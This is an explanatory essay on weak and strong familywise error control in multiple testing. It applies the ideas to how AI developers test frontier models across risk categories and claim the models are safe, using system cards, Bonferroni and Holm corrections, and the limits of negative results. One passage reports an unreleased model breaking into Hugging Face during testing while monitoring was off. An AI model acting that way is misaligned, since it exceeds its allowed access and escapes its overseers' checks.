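# Weak and strong familywise error control, and the claim that an AI model is safe in every risk category

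## What it means to say that a model is safe in every risk category

AI developers test their most capable models for severe dangers before release, one risk category at a time. Some evaluations measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, others whether it could break into computer networks or escape human control. Developers report these tests, the results and their risk judgments in a system card, a document published at release. Readers of a system card want to know whether the model is safe in every category.

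Statisticians have long studied a closely related problem, how to draw conclusions from many tests at once. They distinguish weak control of error, which is guaranteed only when every hypothesis under test is true, from strong control, which is guaranteed whichever of them are true. If each hypothesis is that the model is safe in one risk category, weak control is guaranteed only when the model is safe in all the categories tested.

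### Risk categories, thresholds and verdicts

A risk category is a named area of possible harm in which a developer assesses a model. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google uses four. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most developers concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber capabilities, and autonomous behaviour. A minority add others, such as unlawful discrimination at scale.

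Each risk category has one or more capability thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives an overview of twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It defines a capability threshold as the point at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. Developers mostly describe these thresholds in words. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. How much help counts as "significant" is a matter of judgment.

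Some thresholds include numbers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, will consider its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. But Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers, unlike the aviation and nuclear industries, typically do not use explicit quantitative risk thresholds. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies, recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

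Most thresholds also measure risk indirectly. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) explains that capability thresholds have become the most common kind for biological risk because developers can measure an ability more easily than a risk, although the ability is a less direct measure. So "below the threshold" usually means that the model lacks some skill, and rarely that the yearly chance of a disaster is below some figure.

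Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of threshold that matter for any claim of safety. An enabling capability threshold marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released the model without extra safeguards. An acceptable deployment threshold applies to a model that already has the ability, and determines whether its safeguards are good enough for release. A model can be over the capability threshold and still be within the deployment threshold.

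Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how the company uses tests to judge whether a model's risk is acceptable. Google identifies scenarios in which a model could cause severe harm and derives "critical capability levels" from them, which are the minimum abilities a model would need for its role in those scenarios. It then runs "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close the model is to each level. Each level has an alert threshold, which a model is meant to reach before the level itself. When a model reaches the threshold, staff and, where needed, outside experts examine it more closely. They may call for safeguards, or conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and adjust the alert. If the model has reached no critical level in any domain, Google deems its risk acceptable. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective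 analysis".

OpenAI sorts models into tiers, and the High and Critical tiers carry extra requirements. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI treated all three models of that family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and judged that none reached High in self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), its next major model, Astra, meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity because, given suitable tools and access, it can find new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) keeps the same three categories and assigns particular evaluations to particular thresholds.

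### Three statements that sound alike

Here, a hazard is a category in which the model's true risk is at or above the stated threshold. This definition lets us distinguish three claims a developer might make after testing.

"We found no hazard" means only that every test came back clean. That can happen because the model is harmless or because the tests were too weak to reveal a hazard.

"Each category is below its threshold" is a joint claim about the model. It is false if even one category is at or above its threshold, whether or not anyone has noticed.

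The claim "the model is safe" is broader still, because it also covers harms that nobody put on the list. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers' frameworks give less emphasis to some prominent risks, including unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery. A model could stay below every threshold its developer has set and still do a lot of harm in these areas.

As developers use the phrase, "the model is safe" does not necessarily imply the joint all-clear. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though it was over the High threshold in two categories, because it judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risks. Whether a joint all-clear is true of that model depends on whether the threshold is for ability or for the risk that remains after safeguards. A claim that doesn't specify which is hard to check.

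Google's rule for accepting risk combines all three statements, about what the assessors saw, what the model can do, and whether it may be released. If the assessment indicates that the model has reached no capability level, Google deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment, because the model "should not possess" the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. The inference from what the assessors saw to what the model can do is only as good as the tests. Bengio and colleagues warn, in discussing red-teaming (the practice of having people attack a system to find its faults), that "the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low". They add that bugs frequently escape detection, particularly when the testers have little access or few resources.

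Developers sometimes misjudge their own models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

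### Testing one category

Statistics has exact terms for the difference between what a test found and what is true. Suppose a developer tests a model in ten risk categories. In each, evaluators give the model 25 dangerous tasks, and the threshold is a true success rate of 20%, meaning the share of tasks the model would complete if given an unlimited number of them. These numbers are invented, and real verdicts rely on expert judgment that no formula captures, but the same logic applies.

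A hypothesis test begins with a null hypothesis, the claim that the analyst will try to disprove. For a single risk category, the null hypothesis might be that the hazard is absent, meaning that the true success rate is below 20%. The alternative hypothesis is that the rate is 20% or more. This is a detection test, because rejecting the null hypothesis means that the evaluators have found a hazard.

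Now suppose the model completes 10 of the 25 tasks. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis, "below 20%", covers many possible rates, so the analyst uses its upper limit of 20%, where a high score is most likely. A model with that rate would complete ten or more tasks about 1.7% of the time, so the p-value is 0.017. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is no greater than a significance level, written α, chosen before the test. At the usual α of 5%, the analyst rejects it if the model completes nine or more of the 25 tasks.

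The test can go wrong in two ways:

| | Hazard absent | Hazard present |
|---|---|---|
| Test rejects | False alarm (type I error) | Hazard found |
| Test does not reject | No alarm, and none needed | Missed hazard (type II error) |

The significance level limits the chance of a false alarm but not the chance of a miss. The chance of a miss depends on the test's power, which is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the null hypothesis is false. Power increases with the size of the hazard. If the model's true success rate is 40%, twice the threshold, the evaluators have a 73% chance of seeing nine or more successes. If the true rate is 30%, still well over the threshold, that chance drops to 32%, so they miss the hazard about two times in three.

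When the test does not reject, the analyst can draw no formal conclusion. Hemerik (2026) writes in *Multiple Testing*, a set of lecture notes, that failing to reject a hypothesis does not mean concluding that it is true, and that in this case "we simply do not make a claim at all". Suppose the model completes 7 of 25 tasks. Its observed success rate is 28%, which is above the 20% threshold, but the p-value is 0.22, so the test does not reject. It would be absurd for the evaluators to report that they had shown the rate to be below 20% when their best estimate is above it. They have too few tasks to conclude either way.

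Hemerik also remarks that a type II error is in a sense not an error, because an analyst who does not reject makes no claim that could be false. This is fair for a scientist who leaves the question open, but not for a developer who takes the clean result as a reason to release the model, because that developer is claiming that the category is below its threshold. Declaring a category safe when it contains a hazard is a false clearance. The 5% significance level of a detection test does not indicate how often false clearances will happen.

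### Ten tests at once

If a model is tested once in each of ten risk categories, the claim that it poses "no hazard in any category" relies on all ten tests. Statisticians call such a set of tests a family. Which tests belong to the family depends on the claim. If a developer makes a claim only about biological weapons, the family includes only the tests for that category.

A family goes wrong more easily than any one of its members. Suppose that no hazard exists in any of the ten categories, that the tests are independent of each other, and that each has exactly a 5% chance of a false alarm. Each test then stays silent, as it should, with probability 0.95. All ten stay silent with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60. That leaves a 40% chance of at least one false alarm about a model with nothing wrong with it. In general, as Hemerik shows, the chance for m such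 tests is

1 − (1 − α)^m.

The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection in a family of tests. If the tests are independent, each is run at the 5% level, and every null hypothesis is true, the rate is 14% for three tests, one for each of OpenAI's categories, and 64% for twenty.

The 40% figure depends on those assumptions. A model just under the threshold in every category would have a 38% chance of a false alarm under the nine-success rule, which is close to 40%. A model with a true success rate of 10% in every category would set off a false alarm in only about one in two hundred rounds of testing. The figure can also change if the tests are not independent, but it cannot exceed 50%, the sum of the ten separate chances.

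The GPT-5.6 system card gives a real example of many tests run side by side. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies for various kinds of disallowed content. It then compared the rates with those from a similar simulation of the previous model, GPT-5.5. Using a 10% significance level "without correcting for multiple comparisons", it found two significant changes: more disallowed sexual content (0.07% of replies, up from 0.05%) and fewer disallowed replies about mental health. At that level, ten independent comparisons between two models that behaved identically could produce at least one spurious difference 65% of the time. Because OpenAI was comparing the model with its predecessor rather than with a danger threshold, the result has no direct bearing on the verdicts in its three tracked categories. But it shows that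 the arithmetic applies to the kind of tests developers already run, and OpenAI deserves some credit for stating that it made no correction.

These false-alarm figures all assume that no category contains a hazard, a hypothesis statisticians call the global null. But each of the ten categories may or may not contain a hazard, so there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible configurations, and the global null describes only one of them. If one category contains a hazard, the tests for the other nine have a 37% chance of raising at least one false alarm, and the tenth test may miss the real hazard. If all ten categories contain hazards, false alarms are impossible and the only possible errors are misses.

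Testers do not know in advance which configuration of hazards the model has. Under which configurations can tests support each of the three statements: "we found no hazard", "each category is below its threshold" and "the model is safe"?

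## Weak and strong control of the familywise error rate

A developer who wants to limit false alarms across ten risk categories has to decide which combinations of hazards the limit should cover. A procedure with only weak control may keep the familywise error rate at 5% for a model with no hazards but let it rise to 37% for a model with one. A procedure with strong control keeps the rate at or below 5% for all 1,024 possible combinations.

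### Definitions

Suppose the evaluators run a detection test in each of m categories, and let V be the number of false alarms. In symbols, the familywise error rate, or FWER, is

FWER = P(V ≥ 1).

The familywise error rate (FWER) depends on the model, because only a category without a hazard can produce a false alarm. A procedure has weak control at level α if its FWER is at most α whenever all m null hypotheses are true. It has strong control at level α if its FWER is at most α no matter which of them are true.

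Strong control at 5% means that in at least 95% of rounds of testing, every category the evaluators flag contains a hazard. (A round in which they flag nothing counts as a success.) Hemerik warns that this does not guarantee a 95% chance that the list of flagged categories is correct once the evaluators have flagged something. If a model has no hazards, every such list is wrong, even if the evaluators rarely produce one.

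The theory goes back to a 1953 manuscript by the statistician John Tukey, *The Problem of Multiple Comparisons*. Benjamini and Braun (2002), in *John Tukey's Contributions to Multiple Comparisons*, describe it as the first comprehensive account of the field and credit it with setting much of the research agenda for the next 35 years. Later authors, including Frane (2019) in *Some clarifications regarding power and Type I error control for pairwise comparisons*, still cite Hochberg and Tamhane's textbook *Multiple Comparison Procedures* (1987) for the definitions of weak and strong control.

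Many statisticians now treat strong control as the only kind worth having. Romano, Shaikh and Wolf (2011), in *Consonance and the Closure Method in Multiple Testing*, call weak control "only of limited use" and from then on use "control" to mean strong control. Hemerik follows the same convention and writes that methods with only weak control guarantee only that they will probably reject nothing when all the hypotheses are true. But in an earlier paper, *Formalized Data Snooping Based on Generalized Error Rates* (2008), Romano, Shaikh and Wolf repeat other statisticians' remark that people often ignore the distinction.

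Weak control is especially inadequate for testing AI models. Evaluators test for dangerous capabilities because they think a model may have some, but weak control's guarantee no longer holds if the model has even one. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 was over its High threshold in two of three categories. If we count being over that threshold as a hazard, the global null was false for GPT-5.6, and weak control would not have limited the chance of a false alarm in the third category.

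### Global tests

The simplest way to get weak control is to run a global test, a single test of the global null. Hemerik describes several, all based on the m separate p-values. Three are commonly used, and with ten categories and α at 5% they work as follows.

Bonferroni's global test looks only at the smallest p-value. It rejects the global null if that p-value is at most α/m, here 0.005.

Simes' test sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, the second smallest with 2α/m, and so on up to α for the largest. It rejects if any p-value is at or below its cutoff. Several moderately small p-values can therefore lead to a rejection even if none is small enough for Bonferroni.

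Fisher's combination test adds up the evidence from all the categories. Its statistic is

T = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₘ).

If the global null is true and the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, T follows a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. For ten categories, the test rejects when T is above 31.4.

The tests are sensitive to different patterns, as three invented sets of results show:

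| The ten p-values | Bonferroni | Simes | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 0.001, nine of 0.50 | Rejects | Rejects | Does not reject (T = 26.3) |
| Five of 0.02, five of 0.50 | Does not reject | Rejects | Rejects (T = 46.1) |
| Ten of 0.20 | Does not reject | Does not reject | Rejects (T = 32.2) |

Bonferroni's test is valid however the p-values depend on each other. Simes' test needs an assumption about dependence, though Hemerik says it is quite hard to find a case where it fails. Fisher's test is the most sensitive to dependence, because it tends to reject too often when the p-values are positively dependent. They could easily be positively dependent if evaluators use the same tools and prompting methods in every category.

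Whichever test the evaluators use, rejecting the global null is evidence only that at least one category contains a hazard. In the last row of the table, they would have evidence of a hazard somewhere but no reason to suspect one category more than another. Romano and colleagues give a medical example. Suppose researchers compare a drug with a placebo for headaches and for muscle pain. They reject the hypothesis that the drug helps with neither, but they can't reject either hypothesis when they test the two separately. The drug seems to do some good, but its maker cannot promote it for either complaint.

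Goeman and Solari (2020), in *Comparing three groups*, call such a finding "tantalizing but not informative" when researchers care about the separate comparisons. They also describe studies in which it is informative. For example, a researcher who divides patients into underweight, normal and overweight may only want to know whether weight is associated with the outcome at all. Similarly, an AI developer that holds back any model with a hazard in any category could act on the global result alone. But a developer that plans to add safeguards needs to know which category is hazardous, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

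### Using a global test as a gate

Evaluators who want to flag individual categories might first test the global null at 5%. If that test does not reject, they stop and flag nothing. If it does, they test each category separately at 5%, with no further correction.

This procedure has weak control because, when no category contains a hazard, the gate opens at most 5% of the time, and no false alarm can happen while it is shut. This holds whatever the evaluators do after the gate opens. Weak control requires so little that they could flag all ten categories every time and still have it.

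Now suppose that a model is blatantly dangerous in one category, with a true success rate of 80% on the cyberattack tasks. As in the earlier example, each category has 25 tasks and the threshold is 20%. A Bonferroni gate opens if the model completes 12 or more tasks in any category, and this model would do so on the cyberattack tasks alone more than 99.9% of the time. The evaluators then test the other nine categories at 5% each. If the model is safe in all nine and the tests are independent, there is a 37% chance that the evaluators will report at least one nonexistent hazard along with the real one, the same chance of a false alarm as with no gate.

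The classic procedure of this kind is Fisher's protected least significant difference, which compares the averages of several groups, such as patients on different treatments. Researchers first run an analysis of variance, a global test of whether all the averages are equal. If that test rejects equality, they compare every pair of groups with unadjusted tests.

With exactly three groups, Fisher's procedure does have strong control. Frane explains why case by case. If all three averages are equal, weak control is enough. If two are equal and the third differs, only one of the three pairwise null hypotheses is true, so only one comparison can produce a false rejection, and the evaluators test it at 5%. If all three differ, no false rejection is possible. Frane checked this with a million simulated experiments for each of 45 combinations of group size, distribution and averages, and the highest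 FWER was the nominal 5%.

Using the gate alone can also detect more differences in this case. Goeman and Solari give an example of a trial with 20 patients each on placebo, a low dose and a high dose, in which the unadjusted p-values for the three comparisons are 0.027, below 0.001 and 0.037. An analysis of variance followed by Tukey's correction, a common choice, finds only the difference between placebo and the high dose. An analysis of variance followed by unadjusted tests finds all three differences while keeping the same 5% limit on false alarms.

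Fisher's procedure loses this protection with four groups. If three averages are equal and the fourth is far from them, the fourth can make the overall test significant, and the procedure then makes three comparisons whose null hypotheses are all true. According to *Multiple Comparisons*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, Hayter (1986) found that the procedure's error rate could reach about 29% with six groups.

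The argument for three groups of patients relies on a logical link between the hypotheses: if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C, so it is impossible for exactly two of the three null hypotheses to be true. Risk categories have no such link, because a model can have a cyber hazard and none in biology or self-improvement. With three categories, if one has a blatant hazard and the other two have none, the chance of a false alarm is already almost 10%. A gate followed by unadjusted tests therefore gives strong control for two risk categories but not for three or more.

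A newer and very popular method from Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) also provides weak control. It is designed to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false rejections among all rejections, where the share counts as zero if there are no rejections. The procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most kα/m, and rejects the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values. If no category contains a hazard, every flagged category is a false alarm, so the share is 100% whenever the evaluators flag anything. Its expected value is then the probability of flagging anything, which is the FWER. Limiting the false discovery rate therefore also limits the FWER under the global null.

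When some hazards are real, the false discovery rate and the familywise error rate differ. Suppose five categories have blatant hazards, five have none, and the tests are independent. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% keeps the expected share of alarms that are false to 2.5%, but the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Someone screening thousands of genes for further study can tolerate a few false leads, but a developer with ten categories, each of which may call for expensive safeguards, may well prefer to limit the chance of any false alarm.

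Researchers can easily miss the problem if they check a procedure only under the global null. Frane criticises a simulation study by Félix and Menezes (2018) that compared ten procedures and judged Benjamini–Hochberg the best overall. The study measured the FWER only when all the group averages were equal. Because it used three groups, this omission did not hide a failure of control, but it would have hidden one if the same design had used four groups.

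### Bonferroni's and Holm's procedures

Bonferroni's procedure is the simplest one that gives strong control. It rejects each null hypothesis whose p-value is at most α/m. With ten categories and α at 5%, the evaluators flag a category only if its p-value is 0.005 or less.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that m₀ of the m categories are clean. Each clean category has a chance of at most α/m of causing a false alarm. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. So

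FWER ≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α.

Nothing in the argument depends on which categories are clean, or how many, or whether the tests are independent.

Unlike a global test, Bonferroni's procedure identifies particular categories. Critics have sometimes overlooked this, as when Perneger (1998) compared the procedure to a doctor ordering 20 laboratory tests for a patient and learning only that some are abnormal, "without further detail". In another paper, Frane replied that this description fits a single global test, whereas Bonferroni's strong control allows a statement about each hypothesis.

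The proof also shows that the procedure can be stricter than necessary. If half of the ten categories contain hazards, m₀ is five and the FWER is at most 2.5%, half of what the evaluators were prepared to accept. They cannot use a looser cutoff from the start because they do not know m₀. Holm's procedure removes much of the excess strictness by loosening the cutoff after each rejection, since each rejection is evidence that m₀ is smaller.

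Holm's procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with α/m, the second smallest with α/(m − 1), the third with α/(m − 2), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its cutoff. The evaluators flag every category whose p-value came before that one. Because the first cutoff is the same as Bonferroni's and the later ones are looser, Holm's procedure flags everything that Bonferroni's does and sometimes more.

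Here is an invented example with five categories and α at 5%:

| Category | p-value | Unadjusted cutoff | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Holm's verdict | Holm-adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0100 | Flag | 0.005 |
| Biological weapons | 0.012 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | Flag | 0.048 |
| Chemical weapons | 0.015 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | Flag | 0.048 |
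| Self-improvement | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0250 | Stop | 0.060 |
| Loss of control | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0500 | Not reached | 0.200 |

Holm's procedure flags three categories, Bonferroni's flags only cyberattack, and unadjusted testing flags four. The adjusted p-value in the last column is the smallest α at which Holm's procedure would still flag the category. As Hemerik points out, adjusted p-values have no independent meaning, since each may depend on the others. For example, the biological result of 0.012 is too large for the first cutoff of 0.01, and the evaluators flag that category only because they have already flagged cyberattack. If the cyberattack result had been 0.02, they would have flagged nothing.

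Holm's procedure keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below α, even though a finding in one category loosens the standard for another. If the procedure raises any false alarms, every rejection before the first one was correct. All m₀ clean categories were therefore still undecided when the first false alarm occurred, so the cutoff at that step was at most α/m₀. Some clean category must then have had a p-value of α/m₀ or less. By Bonferroni's argument, the chance of that is at most m₀ × α/m₀, or α.

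*The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (Goeman and Solari, 2012) extends this reasoning well beyond Holm's procedure. Each step may assume that all earlier rejections were correct, because if one was wrong, a false alarm has already happened and another doesn't increase the FWER. Goeman and Solari prove that a limited form of weak control at each step gives strong control of the whole sequence, provided that the procedure also meets a monotonicity condition. Roughly, rejecting more hypotheses must never make the remaining ones harder to reject.

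Varying the number of hazards shows the gap between the procedures most clearly. The figures below are FWERs for ten categories at a nominal 5%. They assume independent tests, exactly uniform p-values in the clean categories, and hazards so obvious that every procedure detects them. The gate is Simes' test.

| Blatant hazards | Unadjusted tests | Gate, then unadjusted tests | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni | Holm |
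|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 5% | 5% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 9% | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 23% | 23% | 14% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 9 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The four procedures with at least weak control are almost indistinguishable in the top row, so a developer who calibrated them only on models known to be harmless could not tell which had strong control.

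### Closed testing

Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel (1976) found a general method for turning global tests into a procedure with strong control. Because which categories are clean is unknown, the method, called closed testing or the closure method, tests every possible set of clean categories.

The ten categories have 1,023 non-empty subsets. For each subset, the evaluators run a global test, at the 5% level, of the hypothesis that none of its categories contains a hazard. They flag a category only if they reject the hypothesis for all 512 subsets that include it.

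Testing all 1,023 subsets makes the proof short. The truly clean categories form one of those subsets. Its null hypothesis is true, so its test rejects with a probability of at most 5%. A false alarm can occur only if that test rejects, because every clean category belongs to that subset. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, and the evaluators don't need to know which categories are clean.

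Closed testing also explains what is wrong with the gate. Evaluators who use a gate followed by unadjusted tests run only 11 of the 1,023 tests in closed testing, one for all ten categories together and one for each category alone. If the model has a single hazard, the other nine categories are clean, but the evaluators never test those nine together. With three groups of patients, no combination of hypotheses lies between the global null and the single comparisons, so Fisher's procedure includes every test that closed testing requires.

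In practice, evaluators don't need to run a thousand tests, because closed testing with Bonferroni's global test for every subset flags exactly the same categories as Holm's procedure. In the five-category example, self-improvement has a p-value of 0.03 but is not flagged because of one subset, its pair with loss of control. Bonferroni's cutoff for a pair is 0.025, and neither self-improvement's 0.03 nor loss of control's 0.20 meets it. The evaluators cannot rule out that both categories are clean, so they flag neither.

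Using Simes' test for the subsets gives Hommel's procedure, which never flags fewer categories than Holm's and sometimes flags more. Suppose the loss-of-control result had been 0.04 instead of 0.20. Holm's procedure would still stop at 0.03, but Hommel's would flag all five categories, because Simes' test rejects a pair when both its p-values are at most 0.05. Unlike Holm's, Hommel's procedure relies on the assumption about dependence that Simes' test requires.

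Hemerik notes that any procedure with strong control either is a closed testing procedure or can be replaced by one that rejects at least as much. Evaluators who want strong control over a handful of risk categories therefore have little reason to invent their own method. Holm's procedure requires no assumption about how the tests depend on each other and is simple enough to do by hand.

### Strong control does not limit missed hazards

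Statisticians developed much of this theory for problems in which the main concern is a false rejection. In a typical drug trial, the null hypothesis is that the treatment has no effect. Huque and Röhmel (2010), in *Multiplicity Problems in Clinical Trials*, warn that failing to adjust for many tests can lead to "an easy approval of an ineffective treatment". Controlling the FWER protects patients against such approvals.

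In a detection test, the null hypothesis is that the category is safe, so the same control protects the developer from the expense and delay of a false rejection. Missed hazards could get people hurt, but controlling the FWER does not limit them. Evaluators who never flagged anything would have an FWER of zero and therefore strong control. Limiting false clearances requires clearance tests, in which the null hypothesis is that the hazard is present.

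Correcting detection tests for multiplicity makes misses more common. With 25 tasks and a threshold success rate of 20%, an uncorrected test flags a category at nine successes, while Bonferroni's correction for ten categories requires twelve. The chance of catching a model whose true success rate is 40% falls from 73% to 27%. For a true rate of 30%, it falls from 32% to about 4%. Suppose a model has a true rate of 30% in all ten categories and the tests are independent. Uncorrected tests would miss all ten hazards about 2% of the time, while Bonferroni's or Holm's procedure would miss them all about 64% of the time.

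## Why finding no hazard does not show that there is none

Suppose a developer tests a model in ten risk categories, every test comes back clean, and the developer announces that none of the ten contains a hazard. The developer is now asserting the global null. The detection tests only assumed it, in order to look for evidence against it. To assert it, the developer needs an argument like this:

1. The evaluators tested every category on the list.
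2. No test rejected its null hypothesis.
3. If a category had contained a hazard, its test would probably have caught it.
4. The list covers every kind of harm that matters.
5. Therefore, the model has no hazard.

A reader can check from a system card which categories the evaluators tested and what they found. The list of categories may be incomplete, but that affects the claim "the model is safe" more than the claim about the ten categories. A clean report cannot by itself support the premise about power, which is that the tests would probably have detected a hazard if there were one. Evaluators who gave the model one extremely hard task per category would get ten clean results from almost any model.

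Researchers and regulators in other fields have warned for decades against treating an unrejected null hypothesis as true. In *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration reminds drug companies that a trial may fail to show an effect because it had too few patients. The statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland titled a 1995 note in the *British Medical Journal* *Absence of Evidence Is Not Evidence of Absence*. The European Environment Agency describes the same mistake in research on pollutants, where people often call a study "negative" if it finds no statistically significant hazard.

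If a good test would very probably have found a hazard, its failure to find one is evidence that there is none. The strength of that evidence depends on the test. Altman and Bland's title, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", is therefore too strong if taken literally.

### Mayo's rules for reading a negative result

In *Increasing Public Participation in Controversies Involving Hazards* (1985), the philosopher Deborah Mayo proposed two rules for deciding what a negative result rules out. Her main example was the contraceptive pill. In 1966 an FDA advisory committee reported that it had found no adequate scientific data proving the pill unsafe, and Mayo asked what such a double negative, "no proof of unsafety", could mean.

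She examined a trial in Puerto Rico that researchers had cited against earlier evidence of harm. Between 1961 and 1969, Fuertes and colleagues randomly assigned about 10,000 women to the pill or another method of contraception. Nine of the roughly 5,000 women on the pill developed a blood-clotting disease, compared with eight of the roughly 5,000 in the other group. If the pill had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise 40% of the time. Fuertes and colleagues reported no significant difference in risk.

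By Mayo's rules, a non-significant result is poor evidence that the added risk is below a given figure if such results would be common at that figure, and good evidence if they would be rare. If the pill caused two extra cases per 10,000 women, a difference as small as the one observed would occur half the time, so the trial could not rule out a risk of that size. If the pill caused two extra cases per 1,000, a difference that small would occur only 2% of the time, so the trial gave good grounds for ruling that risk out. Mayo calculated that each group would have needed about a million women for a negative result to rule out one extra case per 10,000.

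She compares the trial to a bathroom scale that displays whole pounds. If the reading hasn't changed since last week, the owner has probably not gained five pounds but may well have gained half a pound. The owner can decide whether half a pound matters, but that decision doesn't change what the scale can detect. Similarly, developers and governments may disagree about where to set a danger threshold, but a test's power to detect a hazard of a given size is a question of fact.

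Mayo's rules also apply to the earlier example of 25 dangerous tasks and a threshold success rate of 20%. The detection test raises an alarm at nine or more successes, so a score of eight or fewer counts as clean. The table shows how often models with three different true success rates would score at or below the observed score.

| Successes observed | True rate 20% | True rate 30% | True rate 40% |
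|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 25 | 95% | 68% | 27% |
| 4 of 25 | 42% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 of 25 | 3% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

A developer could report any of these scores as "no hazard found". Eight successes rule out very little, because a model well over the threshold would score eight or fewer two times in three. Four successes are good evidence against a true rate of 40%, but a rate of 20% is still quite possible. One success is good evidence that the true rate is below the threshold. Readers can't tell these cases apart if the developer publishes only the verdict and not the number of successes.

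### Correcting for many tests makes a clean report easier to obtain

Correcting for many tests makes misses more common, as the example of 25 tasks showed, so it weakens the premise about power. Suppose each category has a one-sided test with an approximately normal statistic and 80% power at the 5% level against a hazard of a certain size. The cutoff for an alarm is 1.645 standard errors above the value expected at the threshold. For 80% power, the hazard must raise the average result to 0.842 standard errors above that cutoff, or about 2.49 above the value expected at the threshold. Bonferroni's correction for ten categories lowers each test's significance level to 0.5% and raises the cutoff to 2.58. The average result for a hazard of this size is now slightly below the cutoff, so the chance of an alarm falls from 80% to 46%.

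We compare a harmless model with one that has a single hazard of this size, assuming that the tests are independent and that each test of a hazard-free category gives a false alarm at exactly the nominal rate.

| | Clean report, harmless model | Clean report, model with one hazard |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 60% | 13% |
| Bonferroni's correction | 95% | 51% |

The correction makes a clean report more likely for both models, but much more so for the hazardous one. The harmless model is almost five times as likely as the hazardous one to get a clean report without the correction, but less than twice as likely with it.

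Bonferroni's correction also gives developers a perverse incentive to lengthen the list of categories. If a developer adds ten categories in which nobody expects a problem, the cutoff rises again, and the power in each of the original categories drops from 46% to 37%. The longer list looks more thorough, but it makes the evaluators less likely to find a hazard in any given category that originally worried them.

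Researchers have argued over such a correction in AI safety testing. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment on whether GPT-4, then the company's leading model, helped biology experts and students with tasks involved in creating a biological threat. The experts who used the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, but OpenAI reported that the gain was not statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. It said that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" and that the uplift was not large enough to be conclusive.

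The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the correction needless and inappropriate. He thought it had led OpenAI, probably by accident, to under-report a result that should count as significant. He quoted a remark that nine of the ten pairwise comparisons had gone in the same direction. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, identified the correction as the core of the critics' objection.

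Bonferroni's correction is defensible if the aim is to establish which individual measures improved. But the public mostly wanted to know whether GPT-4 helped at all, and a test that pools the evidence, such as Fisher's combination test, is better suited to that question. Marcus therefore had the better argument on that question, although nine comparisons out of ten is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same participants contributed to several of them.

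OpenAI's own summary was fairly careful, but some other summaries were less so. One online post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, even though its author acknowledged in the text that the study lacked the power to detect small effects.

### What drug regulators say about adverse effects

Drug regulators have had to decide whether to correct for multiple testing when the tests are meant to detect harm. None of their guidance concerns AI, but the same reasoning applies to tests for hazards in AI models.

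The European Medicines Agency's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002) asks for strong control of the familywise error rate for confirmatory claims that a drug works. But when researchers run many tests to flag possible harms, it calls an adjustment for multiplicity "counterproductive for considerations of safety". The agency accepts that this leaves false alarms uncontrolled, and expects experts to judge each alarm by what they already know about the drug's pharmacology. It also gives p-values little weight here, and treats a substantial difference in a serious adverse effect as a cause for concern whatever its p-value.

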